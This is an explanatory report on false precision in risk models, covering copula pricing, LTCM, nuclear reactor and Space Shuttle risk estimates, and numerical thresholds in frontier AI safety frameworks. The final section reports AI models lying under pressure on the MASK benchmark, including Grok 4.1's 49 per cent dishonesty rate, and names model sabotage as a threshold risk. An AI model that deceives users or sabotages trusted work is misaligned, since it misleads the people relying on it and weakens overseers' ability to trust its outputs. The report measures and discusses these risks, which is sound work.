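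The copula also gave traders at different banks a common language. Two traders close to a deal in the evening could agree on a correlation of, say, 12 per cent and adjust the price the next morning if the market had moved. In 2004 J.P. Morgan tried to get the whole market to quote prices with Vasicek's simple formula for large pools. One member of the team said it didn't matter whether the model was good as long as everyone agreed on it. The proposal did fairly well in Europe but failed in America, where rival banks told people that J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model.

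Later in the decade, quants developed models they preferred to the copula, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that used one, and that bank was a small participant in the market. After the crisis, modellers patched the copula instead of replacing it. They had assumed that creditors always recover 40 per cent of what a bankrupt company owes, and they now let that share fall when the economy is bad.

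All this explains why trading desks kept the copula, but the people who doubted it were mostly not the people who lost the most money with it. The trading desks' losses, perhaps a billion dollars at a bank, did not bring banks down. Citigroup lost $34 billion and Merrill Lynch $26 billion on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities. These CDOs often came from departments that did little modelling of their own. A senior figure at one firm that managed such CDOs gave a blank stare when asked about its correlation model, because the firm had none. Other firms ran optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn large AAA tranches.

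### Numbers for people who don't trust you

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers standardised its cost-benefit analysis while railways, power companies and rival agencies were opposing its dams and flood defences. British actuaries, who were more trusted, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could replace their judgement of whether an insurer was sound. If Porter is right, a scandal should make an institution's numbers more uniform, though not necessarily more accurate. Roughly this happened after Enron, when auditors who distrusted traders' valuations demanded not a better model but an observable correlation, which the copula could supply.

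Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He thought auditing had spread largely because it reassures people that somebody is in control, even when it uncovers little. He later extended the argument to risk management. As Millo and Mackenzie (2007) summarise it in *Building a Boundary Object*, organisations stopped treating risk as an external thing to measure and began treating it as something to manage.

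If Power is right, we would expect firms to invest in controls that leave a good record for inspectors, even if the controls change little else. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office fits this account well, since it kept recording breaches of its limits while its portfolio grew. But Goldman Sachs cut its mortgage holdings when losses exceeded VaR, which is hard to square with Power's account and suggests that the same kind of control can be mostly for show at one bank but affect decisions at another.

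In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure the public about disasters nobody knows how to handle. One of his cases is the oil industry's plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Nobody had cleaned up a spill of that size in open water, so the planners extrapolated from small ones. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled somewhat more oil than the plan covered in 1989, the barge that was supposed to arrive within about five hours took more than twelve.

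Clarke's argument implies that such documents will be most common where experience is scarcest and the need to reassure people is greatest, as with many new technologies. The argument doesn't fit the copula, because traders used that model every day to decide what to buy and sell. It comes closer to fitting UBS's stress tests, from which staff had dropped the harsher assumptions.

### A model the regulator knew was wrong

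Millo and Mackenzie argue that financial risk models succeeded mainly because they helped people coordinate, and less because they were accurate. Their evidence comes from the American options market. In the mid-1970s, traders in Chicago carried printed sheets of Black–Scholes prices to spot underpriced options. As firms grew and began trading in several cities, they used the model to work out how much a whole portfolio would lose if the market moved by, say, 10 per cent. Traders in different places could then plan around the same estimate of the firm's risk.

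The options clearing house, which guarantees trades, required deposits from traders. From 1977 it set them by breaking every portfolio down into simple strategies each night and looking for the breakdown that required the smallest deposit. This came to need so much computing that the clearing house sometimes ignored complicated strategies, and traders complained that it was overcharging them. By 1986 it had switched to the traders' own method of simulating market moves. The two sides then agreed on how to measure a position's risk, though they still argued about how large that risk was.

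The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which set separate capital requirements for brokers, was more sceptical. The crash of October 1987 seemed to justify its doubts. One SEC official recalled that some computer systems had priced the right to buy a share higher than the share itself, which makes no sense. Yet the SEC allowed brokers to use a system based on Black–Scholes in 1994 and gave it full approval in 1997. The same official told the researchers that firms need capital mainly in times of stress, and that "the model is always wrong" because it doesn't provide for those times. But the official also thought the model was good for ordinary business purposes.

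In the early 1990s the clearing house built another version of the system, which treated crashes as far more likely, and used it to set its own deposits. The SEC was still using the original in late 2002. This contrast is good evidence for Millo and Mackenzie's view, because the clearing house, which corrected the model, would have to pay if traders defaulted, while the SEC mainly needed a rule that everyone would accept.

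Millo and MacKenzie's *The usefulness of inaccurate models* concludes that practical usefulness overshadowed the model's failure when people most needed it. But accuracy mattered more than this suggests. In 1990 and 1991 the SEC and the clearing house spent several months comparing the new system with the old rules, and the new one predicted daily gains and losses better. The markets were calm, so the test showed nothing about crashes, but the SEC was still choosing the more accurate of two imperfect methods for ordinary days.

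### Long-Term Capital Management and its imitators

A model can also become less accurate because people use it. MacKenzie has studied several ways this can happen. With portfolio insurance, hedging moved the prices that the model took as given. With the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), other traders imitated the fund's trades.

LTCM's partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, two founders of option-pricing theory. The fund looked for similar assets with different prices and bet that the gap would close. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell shares were both claims on the income of the same oil group, but Royal Dutch shares were more expensive than that income justified. The gaps were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make them worth pursuing. In August 1997 it managed $126 billion, of which only $6.7 billion was its own capital. Its investors earned more than 40 per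 cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its rouble debt, and the hedge fund LTCM lost 44 per cent of its capital in a month. MacKenzie interviewed the fund's partners and its rivals, and in *Arbitrage* he rejects the popular explanation that blind faith in mathematics was to blame. The partners had often built the models themselves and had added safety margins by judgement. They assumed correlations of about 0.3 between the fund's positions, although these had typically been 0.1 or lower over the previous five years. Their risk model put the fund's annual volatility at 14.5 per cent, when it had actually been 11 per cent. They also tested the portfolio against disasters such as a stock market crash or a default by Italy.

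During the crisis the correlations rose to about 0.7. If a fund has n positions of equal size, each with volatility s, and every pair has correlation ρ, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

s × √[n + n(n − 1)ρ]

LTCM had 13 major positions. If all were equally volatile and every pair had the same correlation, the portfolio's volatility would be 5.3 times that of a single position at a correlation of 0.1, 7.7 times at 0.3 and 11.1 times at 0.7. The partners' safety margin, which raised the assumed correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, therefore increased estimated volatility by about 45 per cent. The crisis, which raised the correlation to 0.7, increased it by another 43 per cent. This second increase would turn annual volatility of 14.5 per cent into about 21 per cent, or 6 per cent a month. A 44 per cent loss in one month would still be more than seven standard deviations, so the separate positions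 must also have become much more volatile than the partners had assumed.

MacKenzie thinks the positions moved together because the same kinds of investors held them. Other banks and hedge funds had noticed LTCM's profits and taken similar positions. In July 1998 the bank Salomon Brothers closed its American arbitrage desk and sold its holdings quickly, which caused losses for everyone with the same trades. After the Russian default, nervous managers and investors forced more sales, and each sale pushed prices further against the remaining holders. LTCM could not have seen this danger in past correlations, which came from years when imitators were buying and few had been forced to sell.

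A simpler explanation is that frightened investors everywhere moved into safer assets. MacKenzie tests the two explanations with swap spreads, the gaps between the fixed interest rate on swaps (contracts to exchange interest payments) and the yield on government bonds. Fear of bank failures should widen these spreads in every country. Between early summer and September, they widened by 0.23 percentage points in the United States and 0.40 in Britain, where LTCM had bet that they would narrow. They widened by only 0.07 points in Japan, where LTCM's bets cancelled out, and 0.06 in France, where it had bet that they would widen.

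This pattern fits the forced sale of shared positions and is hard to explain by fear alone. The evidence is limited because it covers only four countries and the data came from LTCM's successor fund, which had an interest in the answer. But nine of LTCM's 13 positions had usable data, and MacKenzie finds price movements consistent with imitation in all nine.

### Checking a model against the market

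Beunza and Stark (2012), in *From dissonance to resonance*, describe a subtler way for traders to make collective mistakes. They spent three years observing a derivatives trading room at a large investment bank, focusing on a desk that bet on whether announced mergers would go through. The traders used models to infer their rivals' beliefs from share prices, and compared these with their own estimates.

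A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $60 if a merger succeeds and $50 if it fails. If p is the market's probability of success and the shares trade at $58, then, ignoring interest,

60p + 50(1 − p) = 58

which gives p = 0.8. A trader whose own estimate is 95 per cent now has a reason to look for something the model has missed. If the shares trade at $59.50 instead, the implied probability is also 95 per cent, and the trader will probably feel reassured and may bet more.

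This is usually a sensible precaution, and Beunza and Stark found that it improved the traders' returns. But the price reflects the bets of other traders with similar models. If they have all overlooked the same obstacle, such as a regulator's objection, their agreement is no evidence that the obstacle is absent. Beunza and Stark distinguish this from ordinary herding, in which people ignore their own opinion and copy someone else's. Their traders think for themselves, but checking their work makes them overconfident. We should therefore expect the largest losses on mergers that nearly everyone thought were safe.

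LTCM's competitors had come closer to copying other traders. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, told MacKenzie that less expert traders watched what Salomon's star traders bought, then adjusted their own models until the same purchase looked attractive. A later observer would have seen that several models agreed and might have taken them for independent evidence.

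### Are exact figures more persuasive?

Another possible reason for false precision is that exact figures make an adviser sound more competent. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes two experiments in which Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested this. In the first, 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who gave answers like "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items with help from an audience, and preferred further advice from people who had suggested figures like $63 rather than $60.

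The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that the participants were responding to apparent confidence, which is not quite the same as expertise. Precision is often a reasonable cue, because people tend to round their answers when they are unsure. It becomes misleading when the digits come from a computer, which will print as many for a bad estimate as for a good one.

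Advisers don't seem to need false precision to be believed. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked people to make forecasts, including of deaths from COVID-19, and then showed them an adviser's best guess with or without a confidence interval. In all but one of the studies, participants were more likely to prefer the adviser's forecast to their own when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Whether the interval was 75 or 95 per cent made no difference. Earlier experiments by the same researchers found that people like confident advisers but don't generally object to uncertain advice. However, participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

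The advantage of numbers over words is also less general than it first appeared. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) confirmed that when an event forecast as improbable happens, forecasters keep more credibility if they gave a number than if they used a word like "unlikely". When the improbable event did not happen, forecasters who used words were judged more credible. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. Credibility also depends on the audience. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking often take high confidence as a sign of incompetence.

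In most of these experiments, strangers judged one another's guesses, with no colleagues, regulators or bonuses involved, so the results can't show how a bank's risk committee behaves. They do weaken the idea that organisations give single figures because nobody would believe a range. A likelier reason is that organisations need the number for tasks that require a single figure. An accountant can't book a profit of "between $2 million and $8 million", and a capital rule has to produce one amount.

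### Was it unreasonable to rely on these models?

Hindsight is a problem for most of this research. The SEC official spoke in 2001 about decisions from the early 1990s, and LTCM's partners had reputations to defend. Even the five early interviews with quants about the copula took place after the correlation crisis of May 2005, which may have lowered their opinion of the model. The interviews still show that criticism was common before the much larger losses of 2007 and 2008, though five quants are a small sample.

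Researchers also tend to study models that have failed. Beunza and Stark chose a desk that had been involved in a notorious loss in 2001, and the copula and LTCM drew attention because they failed disastrously. Many models that experts doubt probably work well enough for decades and are rarely studied, so expert doubt is weak evidence that a model is about to fail. MacKenzie compares LTCM's crisis with the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when investors again rushed to safety but far less money was invested in trades like LTCM's. LTCM's successor fund held broadly similar positions on a smaller scale and roughly broke even that month.

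Relying on an imperfect model can be sensible if the alternative is worse. Before the clearing house adopted its simulations, it charged a flat rate that ignored hedging, and then a strategy-based rate that it could not always calculate properly. VoxEU's *What are risk models good for?* accepts that statistical models can help in regulating individual institutions, but argues that they provide little or no information about extreme or system-wide risk.

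It also matters what the model is used for. Two traders who quote a price as a correlation of 12 per cent can both think the copula is nonsense and still agree a fair deal, because either can refuse the price. A bank that uses the copula to calculate its profit on a ten-year contract will pay the trader's bonus in the first year, but may not learn whether the profit figure was right until the contract ends.

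## Accident probabilities for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

In the 1970s, engineers estimated that a nuclear reactor would melt down once in 20,000 years. They had only a few hundred reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), too little to check such a figure, so they calculated it by probabilistic risk assessment. The American nuclear regulator presented the result in 1975 as evidence that reactors were safe, but told Congress in 1979 that the number was unreliable. It kept the method, which proved much more useful for finding weak points in reactors than for estimating the chance of a meltdown. NASA's managers quoted a far lower accident rate for the Space Shuttle, with hardly any calculation behind it, and the agency lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

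### Event trees and fault trees

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and it melts if it loses cooling water. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a leaking pipe, and traces what happens next if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as "the pumps supply no water", and works backwards to its possible causes. "And" gates join causes that must all occur to produce the failure, and "or" gates join causes when any one of them is enough.

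Suppose a pipe leaks once in 100 reactor-years. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If both fail, the core melts, and the containment building has a one in ten chance of letting radioactivity out. If the pumps fail independently, they fail together once in a million demands, and the yearly chance of a release is

0.01 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹

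or one in a billion. But suppose both pumps stand in the same room, and on one demand in 20,000 a flood has disabled them both. The fault tree now has two branches joined by an "or" gate, and the chance of having no water is about

0.000001 + 0.00005 = 0.000051

The chance of a release rises 51-fold, to about one in 20 million a year. A third pump in the same room would make independent failure of all the pumps a thousand times less likely but cut the total chance of a release by only 2 per cent. Less dramatic causes than a flood can also disable both pumps. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly.

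The trees include a shared cause of failure only if an analyst has thought of it. This limitation also matters for AI, because researchers have cited the nuclear precedent when proposing similar models there.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first American study of reactor accidents, in 1957, estimated how much damage a very bad accident could do but not how likely it was. Some experts refused to give a probability because any number would imply that the probability could be known. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) updated the study in 1965, the estimated damage was worse because reactors had become larger. To put the damage in context, the AEC hired a contractor, which estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.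 The AEC decided not to publish the results.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen warned that the results might be inaccurate because there was so little data.

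About 60 people worked for three years on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which cost $4 million. They analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. With the 100 reactors that the team expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year of a core melt at one of them.

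The executive summary gave more prominence to comparisons with other hazards. According to the summary, a accident that killed 1,000 or more people would happen at one of 100 reactors once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many, and an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, had told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. But the reactor figure was only what Knight would have called an estimate, and the comparison made it seem much more like poker odds than it was.

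The comparison also counted only people who would die soon after the accident. According to a table later in the same summary, an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the chance of the meteorite strike.

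### The Lewis review

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that Rasmussen's study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it, including past critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the estimates too high, and had dealt poorly with failures with a shared cause, which probably made them too low.

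Their worst example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in 10¹² attempts. If one failure in 100 takes the other rods with it, all three fail once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two figures:

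√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurd because it was based on the assumption that shared causes did not exist, yet including it made the answer a thousand times lower than the upper figure.

Better evidence was available for the shutdown system as a whole. Testers had found one such system out of action at a German reactor, the only failure in 659 reactor-years. Lewis and colleagues made some assumptions about how often the system is tested and needed, and estimated a failure rate of about 6 in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate. If they were right, the study's estimate was much more accurate than its method gave reason to expect.

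Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study implied. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged more than 1,600 cables, including 628 that mattered for safety. Rasmussen's team put the chance that such a fire would melt the core at one in 300. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because they ran out of compressed air, but the estimate assumed they could have failed at random at any time. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that has just covered 250 miles on a full tank a 15 per cent chance of covering 500 on the next.

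Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen accepted the main criticism, that the study had understated its uncertainty. The industry mostly objected to the suggestion that the risk might be higher than stated. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, which tends to support Lewis.

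In a statement its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It also called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the study to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

### Three Mile Island

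Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

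Before 1975, regulators worried most about a sudden break in a large pipe. Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances such as power cuts were important contributors to the risk. This was one of the study's best findings, but the NRC publicised the study's least reliable number instead. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the finding.

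Bartel notes that the team's trees did not include operators turning off the pumps after misreading an instrument, and that the team had analysed a different make of reactor. They had, however, predicted that the containment would hold in an accident of this kind.

One accident was weak evidence against the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in the 659 reactor-years that the reviewers had counted by 1978 was 3 per cent. At five times that rate, the top of the study's range, the chance was 15 per cent.

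### A tool for finding weak points

Rasmussen's method had already led to repairs. During the study, the team found that a check valve problem contributed more than anything else to the chance of a core melt in one of the two reactors, and operators of similar reactors dealt with it. The study also drew attention to the danger of a plant losing all its electrical power, although the NRC did not issue a rule on this until 1988.

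A risk model can rank causes correctly even when its total is wrong. If every probability in a fault tree is five times too low, the most dangerous valve still ranks first. But the ranking becomes unreliable when the error affects only some of the causes. Anyone who had set priorities from the 1975 study alone would have ranked fires too low. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, has also argued that plant risk studies assume far fewer mistakes by workers than experience shows.

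The NRC's older rules offer some protection against such errors. They require a plant to cope with a fixed list of accidents, such as a major pipe break, and don't depend on calculating how often each will happen. In 1995 the NRC decided to use probabilistic assessment more widely, but as a complement to these rules and to "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. A plant therefore still has backup pumps and a containment building if the calculated probability is wrong.

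Later studies also filled some of the gaps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) covered five plants and, for two of them, included accidents started by external events. According to Bartel, the report drew on 15 years of new data and found the plants somewhat safer than the 1975 study had.

### Counting the accidents

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. That month, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The flood knocked out the emergency power by disabling several systems that were supposed to back each other up, and three reactors melted down.

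Three Mile Island, the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl and Fukushima count as three accidents or, because three reactors were damaged at Fukushima, five damaged reactors. Counting accidents gives a rate of one per 4,800 reactor-years, about four times the 1975 estimate and just within the study's uncertainty factor of five. Counting damaged reactors gives one per 2,900, about seven times the estimate and outside that range.

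The right count depends on the question. An estimate of the average risk per reactor should count all three Fukushima reactors, since all three melted. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they should count as one accident in judging how surprising the record is. If the true rate was one in 20,000, the chance of three or more independent accidents by 2011 was about 4 per cent. The chance of five or more was about 0.1 per cent, but that calculation treats the Fukushima meltdowns as independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two pumps in one room.

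The observed rate also depends on which reactors and accidents are counted. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, so it is debatable whether to count Chernobyl, a very different Soviet design. Including partial melts at early experimental and gas-cooled reactors would raise the rate. The United States alone has had one core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. At a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt over that period would be about 22 per cent.

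Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, write that catastrophic accidents have occurred orders of magnitude more often than official assessments predicted. This overstates the error in the 1975 figure for core melts. The criticism is fairer for some recent estimates, such as the French manufacturer Areva's claim of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its new EPR reactor. The worldwide rate of such accidents up to 2011 was more than 300 times higher, although it came from older designs, and nobody has run enough new reactors to test the claim.

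Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequences. The record gives some support to his claim about the frequencies, but his claim about accident sequences is hard to reconcile with the doubts about fires and earthquakes that the group, including Budnitz, had expressed in 1978.

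### The Shuttle's two failure rates

NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s but, as Bartel recounts, backed away from them because the results were so uncertain. When the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the agency had no full probabilistic assessment of the vehicle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a fatal failure was. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that the answers ranged from about one in 100 per flight (working engineers) to one in 100,000 (managers). At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

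The record of other rockets suggested a much higher risk. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it slightly below one in 100. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. NASA had argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was necessarily very close to one. Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to one or that it ought to be.

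Engineers also disagreed about the failure rate of the Shuttle's main engines. The manufacturer's engineers estimated one in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers estimated one in 300.

The Shuttle had completed 24 flights safely before *Challenger* was lost. By the 3/n rule of thumb, that record could not rule out a failure rate of one in eight. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights. If the risk had been one in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two Shuttles would have been 39 per cent. At one in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

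After *Challenger*, NASA went back to probabilistic risk assessment. Near the end of the programme, its analysts used what they had learned about the vehicle to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, and put it at roughly one in ten for the early flights and about one in 90 for the last ones. So even the engineers whom Feynman believed may have been too optimistic about the early flights by a factor of ten. The one-in-ten estimate could be somewhat too high, since it implies only an 8 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, but it is compatible with one loss in the first 25 flights.

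The Shuttle example is a poor argument for not calculating risks. Rasmussen's figure, despite its faults, was probably within a factor of ten of the truth. The managers' figure was more than a thousand times lower than the rate at which NASA actually lost Shuttles.

### Can anyone know how safe a reactor is?

Downer and Ramana argue that nobody can know a reactor's chance of catastrophic failure, although regulators treat it as something engineers can know. This objection is more basic than saying the numbers are too low. People trust engineers because bridges stay up and telephones connect. Reactor assessments look like the same kind of knowledge, but there are too few reactors, of too many designs, to confirm a failure rate of one in a million years. The figures deserve less authority than they get, even if the experts who produce them are honest and competent.

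The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, had raised a similar doubt in a footnote to its 1978 review. He questioned whether anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. In January 1979, the NRC instructed its staff to mention this difficulty when they compared nuclear risks with others.

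One reply is that assessors calculate the final figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, many of which can be measured. Lewis and colleagues also defended expert judgement where data are short, noting that racetrack odds match the results remarkably well over time. But gamblers see the result of every race, and the reviewers themselves advised extra caution where there was no experience at all, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Good data on pumps also don't show that the analysts have considered every possible flood.

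Another reply is that the method has worked in practice. Wellock, the NRC's historian, argues in the book *Safe Enough?* that gradual improvements to risk assessment made plants safer and more efficient. In *Book Review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer was inclined to agree but wondered whether "a bunch of shaky numbers" deserved so much credit. Operators also gained decades of experience over the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate.

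These replies justify using the method to decide which valve to fix, because that requires only a rough ranking. They do less to justify officials leaving an accident out of their plans because its estimated probability is very low. Downer and Ramana report that American authorities prepare evacuation zones and stocks of medicine for minor radiation leaks but not for more serious ones. They also cite the siting of the Indian Point plant, 35 miles north of Manhattan. Such decisions depend on the absolute figure, and an error of a factor of 100 could change them.

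## Numerical thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

AI developers have even less experience of the disasters they fear than reactor engineers had in 1975, and they mostly avoid estimating the probability of those disasters. Their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds written in words. The few numbers are mainly test scores, rates of research progress and sizes of harm. The versions discussed here, published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, set no maximum probability of catastrophe.

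This avoids the most obvious kind of false precision. But people can still mistake an exact test score for a measurement of danger, and a company can be just as overconfident when it describes risks in words instead of numbers.

### What the developers promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four main thresholds. They concern models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare specialists needed to invent new ones, sabotage important work that people trust them with, or automate research. Anthropic gives a rough scale for some of these terms. For example, the rare specialists number in the hundreds, and the new weapons must be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

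Anthropic thinks a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks AI is changing too fast to do so. Its promises are also weaker than they used to be. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

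In February 2026 Anthropic turned many of its requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow them alone. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

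OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a higher standard.

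Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes its "Critical Capability Levels" in similar language. In its framework of February 2025, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would enable one that would otherwise be out of reach.

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The graders had links to SaferAI, a nonprofit that favours numerical risk management, so they were unlikely to give verbal thresholds high marks. They also graded what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. But the low scores fit the frameworks' wording. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists the abilities that worry the company but not the chance of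 disaster it would accept.

### The numbers in the frameworks

The clearest exception was xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025), which set numerical limits on two test results. The table sorts the main figures by what they measure.

| Kind of number | Examples |
|---|---|
| Test score | xAI, 2025: dishonest answers in fewer than 1 in 2 cases, and answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
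| Speed of research | Anthropic: twice the normal pace of AI progress; OpenAI: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Size of harm | OpenAI: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; xAI, August 2025: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Probability of harm | None |

Developers also measure uplift in tests of particular models and usually report it as a ratio, but these frameworks do not use the ratio as a limit.

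Defining severe harm by its size identifies which disasters the company should consider, but not how much risk it should accept. Suppose one developer believes its model has a one in 100 chance of causing 5,000 deaths, and another puts the chance for its own model at one in a million. Both are dealing with severe harm as OpenAI defines it, but the definition doesn't give either of them a reason to stop.

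The limits on research speed depend on an uncertain baseline, although they look more like measurements. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so "double the rate of progress" means achieving that gain in one year. If the normal yearly gain is sixfold, an 81-fold year is about 2.5 times the normal pace and well over the threshold. If the normal gain is twelvefold, the same year is only 1.8 times the normal pace and falls short.

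Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that readers could have taken "double" in the February wording to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. The company changed the wording in April to make clear that it meant doubling progress itself. This condition is much harder to meet, since twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce results twice as fast.

Anthropic's original policy included an earlier number that proved impossible to apply, a sixfold "scaling buffer" meant to ensure that models did not become dangerous between one round of tests and the next. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but for a year its policy had implied more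 exact knowledge of its models than anyone had.

### xAI's two limits

The Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge (MASK) benchmark tests whether an AI model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that encourages it to say something else. In August 2025 xAI made a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK its loss-of-control condition for releasing a model.

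xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, published in November 2025, gave a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent for the version that reasons before answering, just under the company's limit of 50 per cent and up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. If the test had 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 46 to 52 per cent, so the result could not show whether the model's underlying rate was above or below the limit. xAI could also influence the result through the model's standing instructions, which include not deceiving users.

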